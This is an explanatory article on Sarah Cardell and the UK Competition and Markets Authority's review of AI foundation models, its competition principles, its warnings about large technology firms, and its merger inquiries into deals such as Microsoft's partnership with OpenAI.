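# Sarah Cardell and the UK competition review of AI foundation models

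## Sarah Cardell, the CMA and its 2023 review of foundation models

Sarah Cardell is chief executive of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the public body enforcing competition and consumer law in the United Kingdom. In May 2023, less than five months after her permanent appointment, the CMA opened a review of foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It wanted to work out early whether many firms would be able to build and sell such models or a few would come to control them. The review led to a report in September 2023, a set of principles for the industry, and later inquiries into deals between large technology firms and AI laboratories.

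Cardell is a competition lawyer. According to her official CMA biography, *Chief Executive*, she was a partner at the law firm Slaughter and May, where she advised on British and European merger and antitrust cases. She also worked on secondment at the Office of Fair Trading, one of the two bodies that the CMA replaced, and was legal partner of the markets division at Ofgem, the energy regulator. She became the CMA's general counsel on 11 September 2013, some months before the new authority began work. Besides legal advice, her brief covered policy, international work and the Digital Markets Unit, the team preparing new rules for large online platforms, as Dunton reported in *Competition and Markets Authority names new chief* (2022). She became interim chief executive in July 2022, when Andrea Coscelli left, and has held the post permanently since 19 December 2022.

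The CMA enforces the general bans on cartels and on abuse of a dominant position, and it also has four powers that matter for AI. It can examine how a whole market works in a market study, and in a fuller market investigation it can impose remedies even where no firm has broken the law. Under merger control, it can block a deal or attach conditions if the deal would substantially lessen competition. It enforces consumer law against businesses that mislead people or treat them unfairly. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can write rules for individual firms with entrenched power in a digital activity. Parliament was still debating the bill for that Act when the review began.

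The CMA's data scientists, engineers and behavioural scientists work in its Data, Technology and Analytics unit, and its Chief Data, Technology and Insight Officer, Dr Karen Croxson, sits on its executive team. Such staff can read machine-learning research, question a laboratory about its training methods and check a firm's account of its own systems. The CMA had also been scanning for new technologies, and had made foundation models one of its priorities in 2022. For the review, it compiled published scores for seven families of models on four standard tests and sorted about 160 models by licence. It did not run its own tests, so the comparison has gaps and depended on what developers and other researchers had chosen to publish.

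### What a foundation model is, and who supplies what

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Most of those available in 2023 were transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), published on 18 September, describes in plain terms how they work. Developers break the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model learns the statistical relations between them. It also learns which tokens give context to others, through a mechanism called self-attention. In a sentence about swimming across a river to the other bank, "swam" and "river" show that "bank" means the side of the river. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that the training process repeatedly adjusts. A model's size is the number of parameters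 it has.

The value chain, the sequence of steps from raw inputs to a finished product, begins with chips. Training a foundation model requires too many calculations for ordinary processors, so developers use accelerators, which are chips that run calculations in parallel. NVIDIA was the main supplier in 2023. Google made its own accelerators but offered them only through its cloud.

Developers also need compute, the processing power of large numbers of these chips working together. Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,048 NVIDIA chips for 21 days. Few developers own data centres on that scale, so most use a cloud provider, and the CMA found three ways of doing so. A developer can pay the going rate, which is expensive and doesn't guarantee capacity. It can reserve capacity, typically for one or three years, but may then wait six to nine months for it. Or it can form a partnership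 with the provider, which brings lower rates and higher priority for capacity. Only a few developers had secured a partnership, and some described one as necessary for building a foundation model. Microsoft was the exclusive cloud provider to OpenAI, in which it had invested billions of dollars, and Google supplied cloud services to Anthropic, in which it had also invested.

Data is the other main input. Developers mostly used text and images scraped from the public web for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage. LLaMA, GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion all relied entirely on freely available sources. Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller and more carefully chosen data to improve its behaviour or to specialise it, for instance in legal drafting.

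The second stage costs far less than the first. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4, while researchers spent about $300 fine-tuning LLaMA to make the chatbot Vicuna-13B. A newcomer can therefore compete cheaply at the second stage if somebody else has paid for the first and released the result. This is why so much of the review concerns the difference between open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which the developer keeps to itself or lets customers use only through a controlled connection (an API).

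The businesses that put models into products are at the end of the chain. They can build their own model, as Bloomberg did for its financial terminals, or fine-tune somebody else's. They can also buy API access, as the language-learning company Duolingo did, or write a plug-in for a service such as ChatGPT. In 2023 the CMA cited Boston Consulting Group estimates that a new cutting-edge model costs $50 million to $90 million or more, and that adapting an existing one to a related task costs $10,000 to $100,000. Running a model also costs money because every answer uses some compute, whereas many other digital services can serve another user almost for free.

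Google, Microsoft and Amazon were active at nearly every step. They owned data centres, developed models and sold products that could use them. This integration can make services cheaper and help them work together. It also means a start-up may have to buy computing power from a company whose models compete with its own.

### How the CMA ran the review

The CMA launched the review on 4 May 2023 with a short document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), which has the same title as the later report. Cardell and the chair, Marcus Bokkerink, signed the foreword. They argued that the internet and the smartphone had set off a burst of new companies, and that such a burst could give way to concentrated market power without conditions that favoured competition. They asked how the markets for foundation models and their uses could evolve, what opportunities and risks this would bring for competition and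 consumers, and which principles would best guide the markets' development.

The CMA divided the review into competition among developers, the effect of models on other markets, and consumer protection. It left out copyright, data protection, effects on jobs, the details of chip supply, and the risks of artificial general intelligence because it considered other authorities or the government better placed to deal with them. Interested parties had until 2 June to write in. The CMA also sent short information requests to laboratories, suppliers and customers, held meetings and read the research. By September it had heard from more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups, academics and others.

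The best-known number in the report is its count of 160 foundation models, which the CMA took from a Stanford University list as of 16 August 2023. It classed 68 as open, 60 as closed to outsiders and 31 as available with limits, with one left over. The count makes the market look more crowded than it was, because Google and its subsidiary DeepMind accounted for 51 of the models, and many on the list were experiments that nobody was selling or that newer models had overtaken. The CMA said it had found no systematic data on usage, customers or revenue that would show who led the market. There were many open models, but test scores showed that the strongest ones were closed. On an examination covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4, and the best version of Meta's open Llama 2 scored 68.9.

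The CMA also did not define a market in the legal sense, which is normally the first step towards finding that a firm has market power (the ability to profitably raise prices or lower quality). The report describes how things could go well or badly and what would affect the outcome, but it does not accuse any company of wrongdoing.

### Good and bad outcomes

In the good outcome for development, several independent firms compete to make the leading models, newcomers can get the inputs they need, and open and closed models exist side by side. In the bad one, only a handful of firms can create and maintain the leading models, which gives them the ability and incentive to keep those models closed and charge unfair prices. The CMA called these outcomes stylised and put no probabilities on them.

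Access to data could affect competition between developers of foundation models. Researchers had estimated that developers might exhaust the stock of high-quality public text within three years, and sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow had begun to charge for their data. If private data became essential, firms with a search engine or a video platform would have an advantage. Search companies also have better access to the open web, because site owners who want to appear in search results are less likely to block their crawlers. One participant told the CMA that cleaning ordinary web data to the standard of a search index would cost tens of millions of dollars. That is a lot for a university, but perhaps not for a well-funded start-up such as the French company Mistral AI, which had raised $113 million four weeks after its founding.

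Larger models trained on more data had so far tended to perform better, and if that continued, the cost of compute would keep most entrants out. But the CMA also pointed to methods for shrinking models, and to the many jobs, such as sorting customer reviews, that a small model can do well enough. It was also unsure how much an early lead would help a developer. One company with a large user base said that extra user feedback had not yet become less useful. However, developers could not use such feedback to improve a model until people had reviewed it for quality and safety.

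Open models were the main counterweight, but a fragile one. A prominent maker of open models told the CMA that it planned to stop developing them. Licences could also restrict use. Meta let most businesses use Llama 2 freely, but required a further licence for any service with more than 700 million monthly users. A firm might also release its models openly while it attracted developers and customers, then close them later.

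The CMA wanted businesses that use models to be able to switch between them easily, and most of those it asked said they already could. But it worried that switching could become harder in future. A short version of the report, also titled *AI Foundation Models* (2023), gives the example of an assistant that learns a person's writing style from their email, searches and documents. As the assistant improves with use, leaving it becomes harder, because a rival would have to start from nothing. For consumers, the CMA hoped for accurate products that they could trust. It feared that models would keep inventing facts, and that chatbots' recommendations would serve a commercial interest rather than the user's needs.

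The launch document had set aside the wider questions of AI alignment, but the September report discussed safety in a few paragraphs. The CMA wrote that competition might not produce enough investment in safety, in which case wider regulation might be necessary. It also saw a conflict within its own recommendations, because open models lower the barriers for new firms but are also easier for fraudsters to use. It left the question of how to balance the two to future regulation.

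### From seven principles to six

The CMA proposed seven principles with the report and defined each in a line in its press release, the CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*. Each would favour some business practices and rule out others, for example:

| Principle | Meaning in September 2023 | A practice it favours or rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for what their models tell consumers | Rules out a shop disowning its chatbot's false answer by blaming the model's developer |
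| Access | Continuing access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions | Rules out a cloud provider refusing compute to a developer because it is a rival |
| Diversity | A lasting variety of business models, open and closed | Favours releasing a model's parameters so that smaller firms can fine-tune it |
| Choice | Enough options for businesses to decide how to use models | Favours a cloud platform that offers rivals' models beside its own, as Amazon's Bedrock does |
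| Flexibility | Freedom to switch models or use several | Rules out a contract that bars a customer from using a second supplier |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive self-preferencing, tying or bundling | Rules out a dominant software firm forcing its AI assistant on buyers of its office programs |
| Transparency | Information about the risks and limits of AI-generated content | Favours labelling a chatbot's answers as machine-made and warning of errors |

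After several months of meetings in Britain and abroad, the CMA issued a final list of six principles in April 2024, alongside a sharper warning about the largest technology firms. According to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models*, flexibility was no longer a separate principle, and choice now covered consumers as well as businesses. Diversity now referred to models and types of model instead of business models. The idea behind flexibility seems to have moved into choice. Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025), a study from a policy programme that Meta runs, treats the final choice principle as mainly about whether models work with one another, which makes switching possible. Participants in the study still confused choice with diversity, and a foreword by the consultancy Accenture, Meta's partner in the work,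 still referred to seven principles.

### Principles that bind nobody

The principles are voluntary, and the CMA cannot fine a company for breaching them. Some overlap with existing law. A dominant firm that breaches the fair dealing principle by tying its products together to shut out rivals may also be abusing its position under competition law, and misleading consumers can break consumer law. The diversity principle has no such backing, since no general rule requires developers to release open models. The access principle has little, because competition law requires a firm to supply its rivals only in narrow circumstances. Yet these two principles bear most directly on the CMA's fear that a few companies will control the inputs.

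The CMA's preference for persuasion attracted attention at once, and the law firm Linklaters titled its note on the report *Carrot beats stick*. More damaging criticism came from businesses that had tried to apply the final principles. Open Loop and Accenture questioned 14 British organisations from September 2024. At the start, 36% had little or no knowledge of the principles, and none knew them very well. Most participants found most of the principles clear, but only 14% agreed that a business could act on the access principle, and 28% said the same of fair dealing. They did not know how much access or transparency was enough, or which firms in the value chain the access principle applied to. Many wanted more specific guidance together with enforcement, especially on transparency and on whether systems work together, though they worried that compliance costs would fall hardest on small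 companies.

This is thin evidence. Fourteen per cent of 14 organisations is two, and Meta, which develops models and releases many of them openly, has an interest in what the CMA decides. One of the study's recommendations is that the CMA should encourage the use of open models. But the complaint about missing thresholds is valid regardless of who makes it. A cloud provider could give a rival some compute, late and at a high price, and claim to have respected the access principle, because the one-line definition contains nothing that would prove it wrong.

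The CMA began this way partly because the technology was moving fast. Cardell said in the CMA press release that the authority should lead the thinking "rather than waiting for problems to emerge". In its March 2023 white paper, the government had also asked existing regulators to guide AI through principles. The CMA argued that rules introduced too early might do harm, because heavy regulation can become a barrier to entry and leave a market more concentrated. In September 2023 the bill giving the CMA new digital markets powers had not yet passed, and the CMA said the principles would inform its approach once it had those powers.

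This is a convincing defence of what the CMA did in 2023. It had not defined a market or identified an offender, so it had little basis for an order. The argument is less convincing as a reason to keep relying on voluntary principles after the new powers arrived, and Cardell did not use it that way. She said she hoped collaboration would work, but "we are ready to intervene where necessary".

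## The April 2024 warning about the largest technology firms

In her *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase* on 11 April 2024, Cardell told competition lawyers in Washington that the CMA had become much more worried about foundation models since its September 2023 report. A few technology firms that already had market power elsewhere were expanding across the value chain, and she thought they could shape the new markets to suit themselves. The CMA put her summary at the top of its press release: "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns." It published a short update paper on the day of the speech and a longer technical report on 16 April.

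### The argument step by step

The argument starts from who controls what. In the update paper, the CMA charted where five large firms were active:

| Firm | Inputs | Models | Existing products that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Compute, data | Development, partnerships, release platform | Search, mobile, PC and office software |
| Microsoft | Compute, data | Development, partnerships, release platform | Search, PC and office software |
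| Amazon | Compute | Development, partnerships, release platform | None listed |
| Meta | Data | Development | Social media |
| Apple | None listed | Development | Mobile, PC and office software |

The concern fits Google and Microsoft best. They sell the computing power developers need and own products through which people are likely to use models. Amazon's main route to customers is Bedrock, its cloud platform for models. Meta did not rent out compute, and Apple supplied neither input. The CMA called the chart illustrative. The chart shows where a firm is present but not how strong it is there.

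A firm that controls inputs and routes to customers can hold rivals back, and the threat that AI poses to its existing business gives it a motive to do so. A start-up with a capable model could build a rival to Google's search engine or Microsoft's office programs, so a cloud provider that sells it compute may be helping a future competitor. Cardell concluded that the incumbents could have both the ability and the incentive to steer the market to protect their power and extend it into new areas.

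This does not show that they would do so. A cloud provider that turns a developer away loses a large customer, who may go to another provider. Refusal pays only if the profits it protects exceed the sales it gives up, and the update paper does not estimate either. In early 2024, however, chips were so scarce that a provider could probably have sold the capacity to someone else, so refusal would have cost it less than usual.

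The case for acting early rested on two further claims. The first was that these markets might tip, meaning that one or a few suppliers take nearly all the business and become very hard to dislodge. This can happen when more data keeps improving a product, when a service adapts to each user, or when every new user makes it more valuable to the others. The CMA admitted that not all AI products have these features. The second claim was Cardell's view that competition authorities could "almost certainly" have responded faster to the rise of the big online platforms. That is a good reason to watch AI closely from the start, but weaker evidence that AI will develop as search and social media did.

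### Inputs, customers and partnerships

The CMA identified three risks. One was that a firm that controls compute, data or expertise could restrict access to them, either to stop others from building competing models or to keep rivals out of a related market such as search. Compute was still scarce, and press reports put the wait for NVIDIA's H100 chip at up to a year. Firms were also competing fiercely for staff. OpenAI had reportedly offered Google researchers pay packages of up to $10 million, and Google had responded with special grants of stock. Microsoft had just hired the chief executive and other staff of the start-up Inflection AI. Cardell accepted that firms may compete for talent, but warned that some hiring deals can have much the same result as buying the company.

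The evidence on inputs was mixed. The CMA found no single source of data that every developer needed. Intel, AMD and the three big cloud providers had released or announced chips to compete with NVIDIA's.

The CMA also saw a risk at the other end of the value chain, where powerful firms could limit customers' choice. People may well use whichever AI service comes with the phone, search engine or office software they already have. The owner of such a product can install its own model by default, bundle the two, or make rival models work less well with it. The CMA's examples were Microsoft, which was putting its Copilot assistant into Office, Windows and Bing, and Google, which was adding its own model to its search engine. It accepted that building models into existing products could benefit customers. It also described a possible loop, in which exclusive access to a leading model strengthens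 a product, the product generates more data, and the data helps to improve the next model.

Partnerships were the third risk, because a large firm could use one to neutralise a company that might threaten it. Some partnerships fall outside merger control, and the CMA suspected that firms might have designed some of them that way. Its main example was Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which it was already examining. But it said such deals can be essential to an independent developer's success, because they bring money and scarce compute and help a model reach customers sooner.

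### What the count of 90 partnerships includes

Cardell said the CMA had found an "interconnected web" of over 90 partnerships and investments involving the five firms in the chart and NVIDIA. CMA staff used public sources to count deals since 2019 between these six firms and companies that build models, use them in products or supply tools and data. They defined partnerships broadly, including cash investments and any relationship that either side had publicly described as a partnership or collaboration. The count could also include uncompleted deals.

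Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and Google's agreement to use data from Reddit both count as partnerships. Some partnerships involve no start-up, such as Microsoft's distribution of Meta's Llama 2. Apple's place among the six firms is doubtful. The CMA understood that Apple had made several investments in AI but could not confirm that any concerned foundation models, so it left these investments off its maps.

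Most of the partnerships did not involve buying a stake of 50% or more, but an investor can influence a company with a much smaller stake, and a supplier of scarce compute may have influence without owning any shares. Several of the six firms often backed the same company. For example, Google and NVIDIA both invested in the video company Runway, and Microsoft and NVIDIA both invested in Inflection. A developer with several backers can make them compete to offer better terms, but the backers also gain a shared interest in its success. The figure of 90 shows that the six firms were involved almost everywhere, but it does not show which of these effects is stronger or whether the firms' involvement was harmful.

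The CMA therefore gave four factors that would make a partnership more worrying:

- either partner already has power over an input that model developers need
- the models are highly capable or very promising
- either partner already has power in a market where the models could be used
- one partner gains influence over how the other develops or uses models, especially if they exchange information and their incentives align

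Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI combined GPT-4 with Microsoft's large cloud business, Windows and Office. It was difficult to determine how much influence Microsoft had over OpenAI.

### Evidence of competition, and the value of open models

The technical report also contains considerable evidence of competition. According to Stanford University's list, developers released over 120 models between September 2023 and March 2024, bringing the known total to over 330. The CMA counted 52 of the new models as open and 21 as closed or limited, which leaves more than 40 unclassified. As in 2023, the number of models is a poor indicator of which developers are winning customers.

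Model performance is better evidence of competition. Google and Anthropic had both released models that they said beat GPT-4 on a range of tests, so OpenAI's lead had narrowed. Small models were improving too. Microsoft reported that its Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, outperformed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on some tests. A small model is cheaper to run and may work on a laptop or phone, which reduces the need for a cloud provider. Yet much of this competition came from the large firms or companies they had invested in. The CMA wanted the large firms to compete hard with one another, but it also wanted independent developers to survive.

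Open models mattered because a business can run one on its own computers and adapt it, without depending on a developer that might raise its price or withdraw the model. The CMA had heard that some businesses experiment with a closed model and later move to an open one to save money and stay flexible. It argued that easy switching puts pressure on suppliers and stops them from raising prices unduly. A good open model therefore limits what the developer of a closed one can charge, even to customers who never switch.

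Open models also make it cheaper to enter the market. The start-up Abacus.AI fine-tuned an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and said the result beat both the original and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model, and customers who need the best model gain little from an open one that is a generation behind.

The CMA had worried in 2023 that developers might stop releasing open models. Mistral AI, which had become known for open models that year, released its newest models under paid commercial licences in 2024.

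### Competition and AI safety

At the end of the Washington session, Cardell answered a question about safety and security. She said they were outside the CMA's direct remit but connected to competition in two ways. First, AI can spread harm automatically and on a large scale when something goes wrong, and she thought that having several models, with appropriate safeguards, would help limit the damage. Second, she noted that the largest technology firms were heavily involved in writing the new safety standards that governments and industry were developing. She welcomed the standards but said they must not become an obstacle to challengers.

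Cardell's first point is strongest for accidental failures, because if every bank relied on the same model, one fault could affect them all at once. The point is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal needs only one capable model with poor safeguards, and more developers means more chances to find one. Her condition that the models have appropriate safeguards is therefore essential.

The CMA still feared that heavy regulation would favour large firms, but it thought safety and competition could support each other. Well-targeted safety rules can give customers confidence in a new product, and competition can encourage developers to make their models safer and more reliable.

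### From the House of Lords to the G7

The CMA had been more cautious in Parliament a few months earlier. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was holding an inquiry, *Large language models*, and its chair wrote to Cardell on 14 September 2023, as she did to the heads of other regulators. Hayley Fletcher, the CMA director who had led the review, gave evidence in person on 21 November. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), she described a range of possible outcomes, from strong competition to a technology "in the hands of the few". The Bishop of Leeds asked how, "beyond wishful thinking", the CMA would stop large firms from concentrating power and driving out challengers, and Fletcher pointed to the CMA's proposed principles.

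That was a weak answer because the principles were voluntary. By April 2024 Cardell could give a stronger one, that the CMA would examine more partnerships under merger law and consider AI when deciding where to use its forthcoming digital markets powers. The CMA also endorsed the recommendation in the committee's 2024 report that the government make market competition an explicit aim of its AI policy.

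The CMA (2024) published its *AI strategic update* on 29 April, after the government had asked regulators to explain their approach to AI. It repeated the three risks and described others beyond foundation models. A platform's recommendation system might favour the platform's own products. Firms might use pricing algorithms in ways that help them collude. An established firm could use AI to identify customers who are about to leave and make special offers only to them, which would make it harder for a new rival to win business. The update reported that the CMA had over 80 people in its data and technology unit and around 70 in its Digital Markets Unit. The coming legislation would also let the CMA test the algorithms of the firms it designated.

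In July, *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) set out three risks that closely match the CMA's. The signatories led the competition work of the European Commission, the CMA, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission. They added a concern that writers, artists and other creators may have to accept poor terms if only a few AI companies are buying their work. They also made interoperability, the ability of different products to work together, a separate principle, and promised to examine closely any claim that it would harm privacy or security. The CMA had included interoperability within its choice principle, and some companies had told the CMA that interoperability might not be feasible for the underlying models. The statement did not commit the authorities to a joint investigation,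 and each kept its own powers and made its own decisions.

The G7 competition authorities issued a communiqué on digital competition in October 2024, after a summit on AI. The main change from the July statement was that more authorities took part. Canada's Competition Bureau (2024) lists the four authorities behind the July statement and those of Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

### The warning in late 2026

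Large technology firms have not kept independent laboratories from building the best models. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Of the five firms in the CMA's chart, only Google, with Gemini 4, still builds one of the strongest public models itself.

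The best open models are some months behind, close enough to be an alternative for many customers, and now come mainly from China. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, led the open models on one index on 3 December. This source of competition is insecure too. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the parameters, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Moonshot has relied on advanced chips in overseas data centres, and the United States began to restrict access to them that month. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access completely, according to the Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).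 The CMA had worried about companies restricting inputs, but in this case a government is restricting them.

OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on the large firms, though on more of them than in 2024. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI and ended Microsoft's right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and within days it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic already had Amazon and Google as investors and cloud suppliers. In November 2025 it announced investments of up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from NVIDIA, and said Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

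Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to cut a laboratory off. Sales help too, and Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. But a new laboratory without that income would find it much harder to secure such contracts. The same few firms also still invest in the leading laboratories, supply them and in some cases compete with them. In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Cardell had described some of the partnerships in similar terms in Washington, and said the CMA might need its merger powers just to find out what was in them.

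## How the CMA decides whether an investment in an AI laboratory is a merger

Between December 2023 and July 2024, the CMA opened inquiries into five deals between large technology firms and AI developers. It decided that it had no power to review four of them because they had not created a "relevant merger situation", the legal condition for a merger review. It cleared the fifth because it saw no realistic prospect of serious harm to competition. A deal can create a relevant merger situation even if no one buys a company or any shares.

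### The test in order

The CMA first asks whether two businesses have come under common ownership or control. UK law recognises three levels of control:

- material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without determining it
- de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice without a majority of the votes
- a controlling interest, which normally means a majority of the votes

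An investor creates a new merger situation when it moves to a higher level of control, but not when it only puts in more money, whatever the amount.

Material influence can come from votes, board seats or a commercial relationship. AI developers depend heavily on cloud providers, so the CMA had to work out when a supply contract gives a provider such influence. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA said that a contract to supply compute or distribute models may confer material influence if it makes the developer so dependent that the supplier can sway its commercial policy. Exclusivity and terms that restrict how the developer sells its technology both suggest material influence.

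The next condition is size. In the 2024 cases, the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million, or the two businesses together had to supply at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. Parliament raised the turnover threshold to £100 million from 1 January 2025. The 25% test remains, but at least one of the businesses must now have UK turnover above £10 million. A deal can also qualify under a "hybrid" test, which requires no overlap between the businesses. One of them must have a 33% share of supply (Latham & Watkins, *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime*, 2026) and UK turnover above £350 million. The other needs only a link to the UK.

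The CMA has four months to send a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, known as Phase 2. The period starts when the deal completes or when the important facts become public, whichever is later, and the CMA can extend it in some circumstances.

A deal must meet all these conditions before the CMA decides whether it may substantially lessen competition. The standard at this early stage, Phase 1, is low, because the CMA need only believe that a merger situation "may" exist and may harm competition in this way.

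Companies generally do not have to notify the CMA of a merger, so its mergers intelligence team looks for deals that deserve attention. Firms with strategic market status, which the CMA has designated as having entrenched power in a digital activity, are an exception. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), such a firm must report a purchase of shares or votes that takes it past 15%, 25% or 50% of a company with a UK connection, if it pays at least £25 million. A compute contract on its own would not trigger that duty.

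### Microsoft and OpenAI before the inquiry

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA removed the 2021 figure from the published version of *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), but the three investments total $13 billion, which implies that the 2021 investment was about $2 billion. Microsoft also received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included anything related to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI kept the right to use and sell its own technology, and the two companies shared revenue. OpenAI had to buy its computing power from Microsoft and host its models on Microsoft's cloud.

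Microsoft's formal powers were modest by comparison. Its voting rights covered little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to OpenAI's parent charity, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed that right.

The CMA passed up two earlier chances to investigate. In 2019 it saw no reason to, because the AI industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. The second chance came on 1 February 2023, when Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new agreements. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had probably had material influence since July 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this. By then the four-month limit for reviewing the influence acquired in 2019 had expired. The CMA could then investigate only if Microsoft's influence rose to de facto control.

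The CMA might have had no power to act in 2019 either. OpenAI had no UK products, so it would have had little or no UK turnover and no share of supply to add to Microsoft's. An early investment in a laboratory can therefore fall below the size thresholds when the investor makes it, and be too old to review by the time the laboratory becomes important.

### What the CMA made of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's parent charity dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later, Microsoft said it had hired him to run a new research laboratory. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft publicly offered them jobs. On 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change. To an outsider, it could look as though Microsoft had overruled the board of a company it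 did not own. The CMA invited comments on 8 December.

The internal documents pointed to a smaller role for Microsoft. It had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, which was unrelated to the partnership. It then had very little direct contact with the board and dealt mainly with Altman and his colleagues. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help, but the staff and executives had organised the petition themselves. Microsoft was consulted on the new board only through Altman and did not have the decisive say. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

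Besides the evidence from the crisis, the CMA looked at how the partnership worked from day to day, under three headings: money and governance, compute, and rights over OpenAI's technology.

OpenAI changed its account of Microsoft's influence during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control, and stressed that it alone decided which models to build. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to exert material influence since 2019. In September 2024 OpenAI made a new submission about Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs", with examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The CMA deleted the details from the published text. OpenAI may have had a commercial reason for changing its account, because it was seeking new investors and a new corporate structure, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use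 the restructuring to gain more influence.

The CMA had evidence beyond OpenAI's own statements. Microsoft's control over compute had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Both companies had initially played down certain consent provisions, and the CMA found many relevant examples in their internal documents.

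There was also evidence that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. OpenAI made a deal with Apple, launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers, and added features for Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors that included Microsoft and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. In December 2023 Microsoft had gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's charity, but it gave up that right in July 2024.

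The largest change came in January 2025, when Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could then use other suppliers for any capacity Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend $100 billion initially. Microsoft kept its exclusivity over the computing behind OpenAI's API.

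### High influence without control

On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but could not set OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft's level of control was therefore legally the same as in 2019, so there was no new merger to review.

That conclusion is reasonable for March 2025. OpenAI had just found other suppliers and investors, which a company under Microsoft's control would have struggled to do against Microsoft's interests. The answer is less clear for a year earlier, when the compute contract was still exclusive. The CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" had control and gave particular weight to the recent changes, so companies can improve their position by altering a deal during the investigation. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* suggests that some of the changes may have been a response to the inquiry. If so, the inquiry may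 have reduced Microsoft's influence over OpenAI without the CMA issuing an order.

The low legal standard makes the decision more open to argument, because the CMA only had to believe that de facto control might exist, not prove that it did. The CMA also said there was no "bright line" between de facto control and material influence. Outsiders cannot easily judge how close the case was because much of the evidence on compute and consent rights is missing from the published version.

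The CMA never went on to assess the competition questions that had worried it. It had asked whether Microsoft could withhold OpenAI's models from rival cloud providers and makers of office software, and how other suppliers of AI computing would be affected if a customer as large as OpenAI bought only from Microsoft. The companies also overlapped in models and chatbots.

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft holds more than 25% of OpenAI. A stake that large usually lets an investor block special resolutions in a UK company and is a common way to gain material influence. But Microsoft already had material influence, so the stake would create a new merger situation only if it helped give Microsoft de facto control. Microsoft also lost its right of first refusal over compute, which is evidence against de facto control.

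### Where the other four cases ended

| Deal | Decision | Question that settled it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | 17 May 2024 | Control | Potential stake under 1%, and no dependence on Microsoft |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Control | Non-voting shares, no board seat and several suppliers |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Size | Low UK turnover and no 25% share of supply |
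| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Harm to competition | Reviewable, but Inflection was a weak competitor |

Microsoft's investment in Mistral was the easiest case for the CMA. Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that could convert into shares, as part of a €120 million round. Mistral agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and to offer its main commercial models there, but it bought most of its compute elsewhere, and its models were also available through Amazon and other channels. The CMA found that Mistral did not depend on Microsoft, and it found no term that required Microsoft's consent to Mistral's plans.

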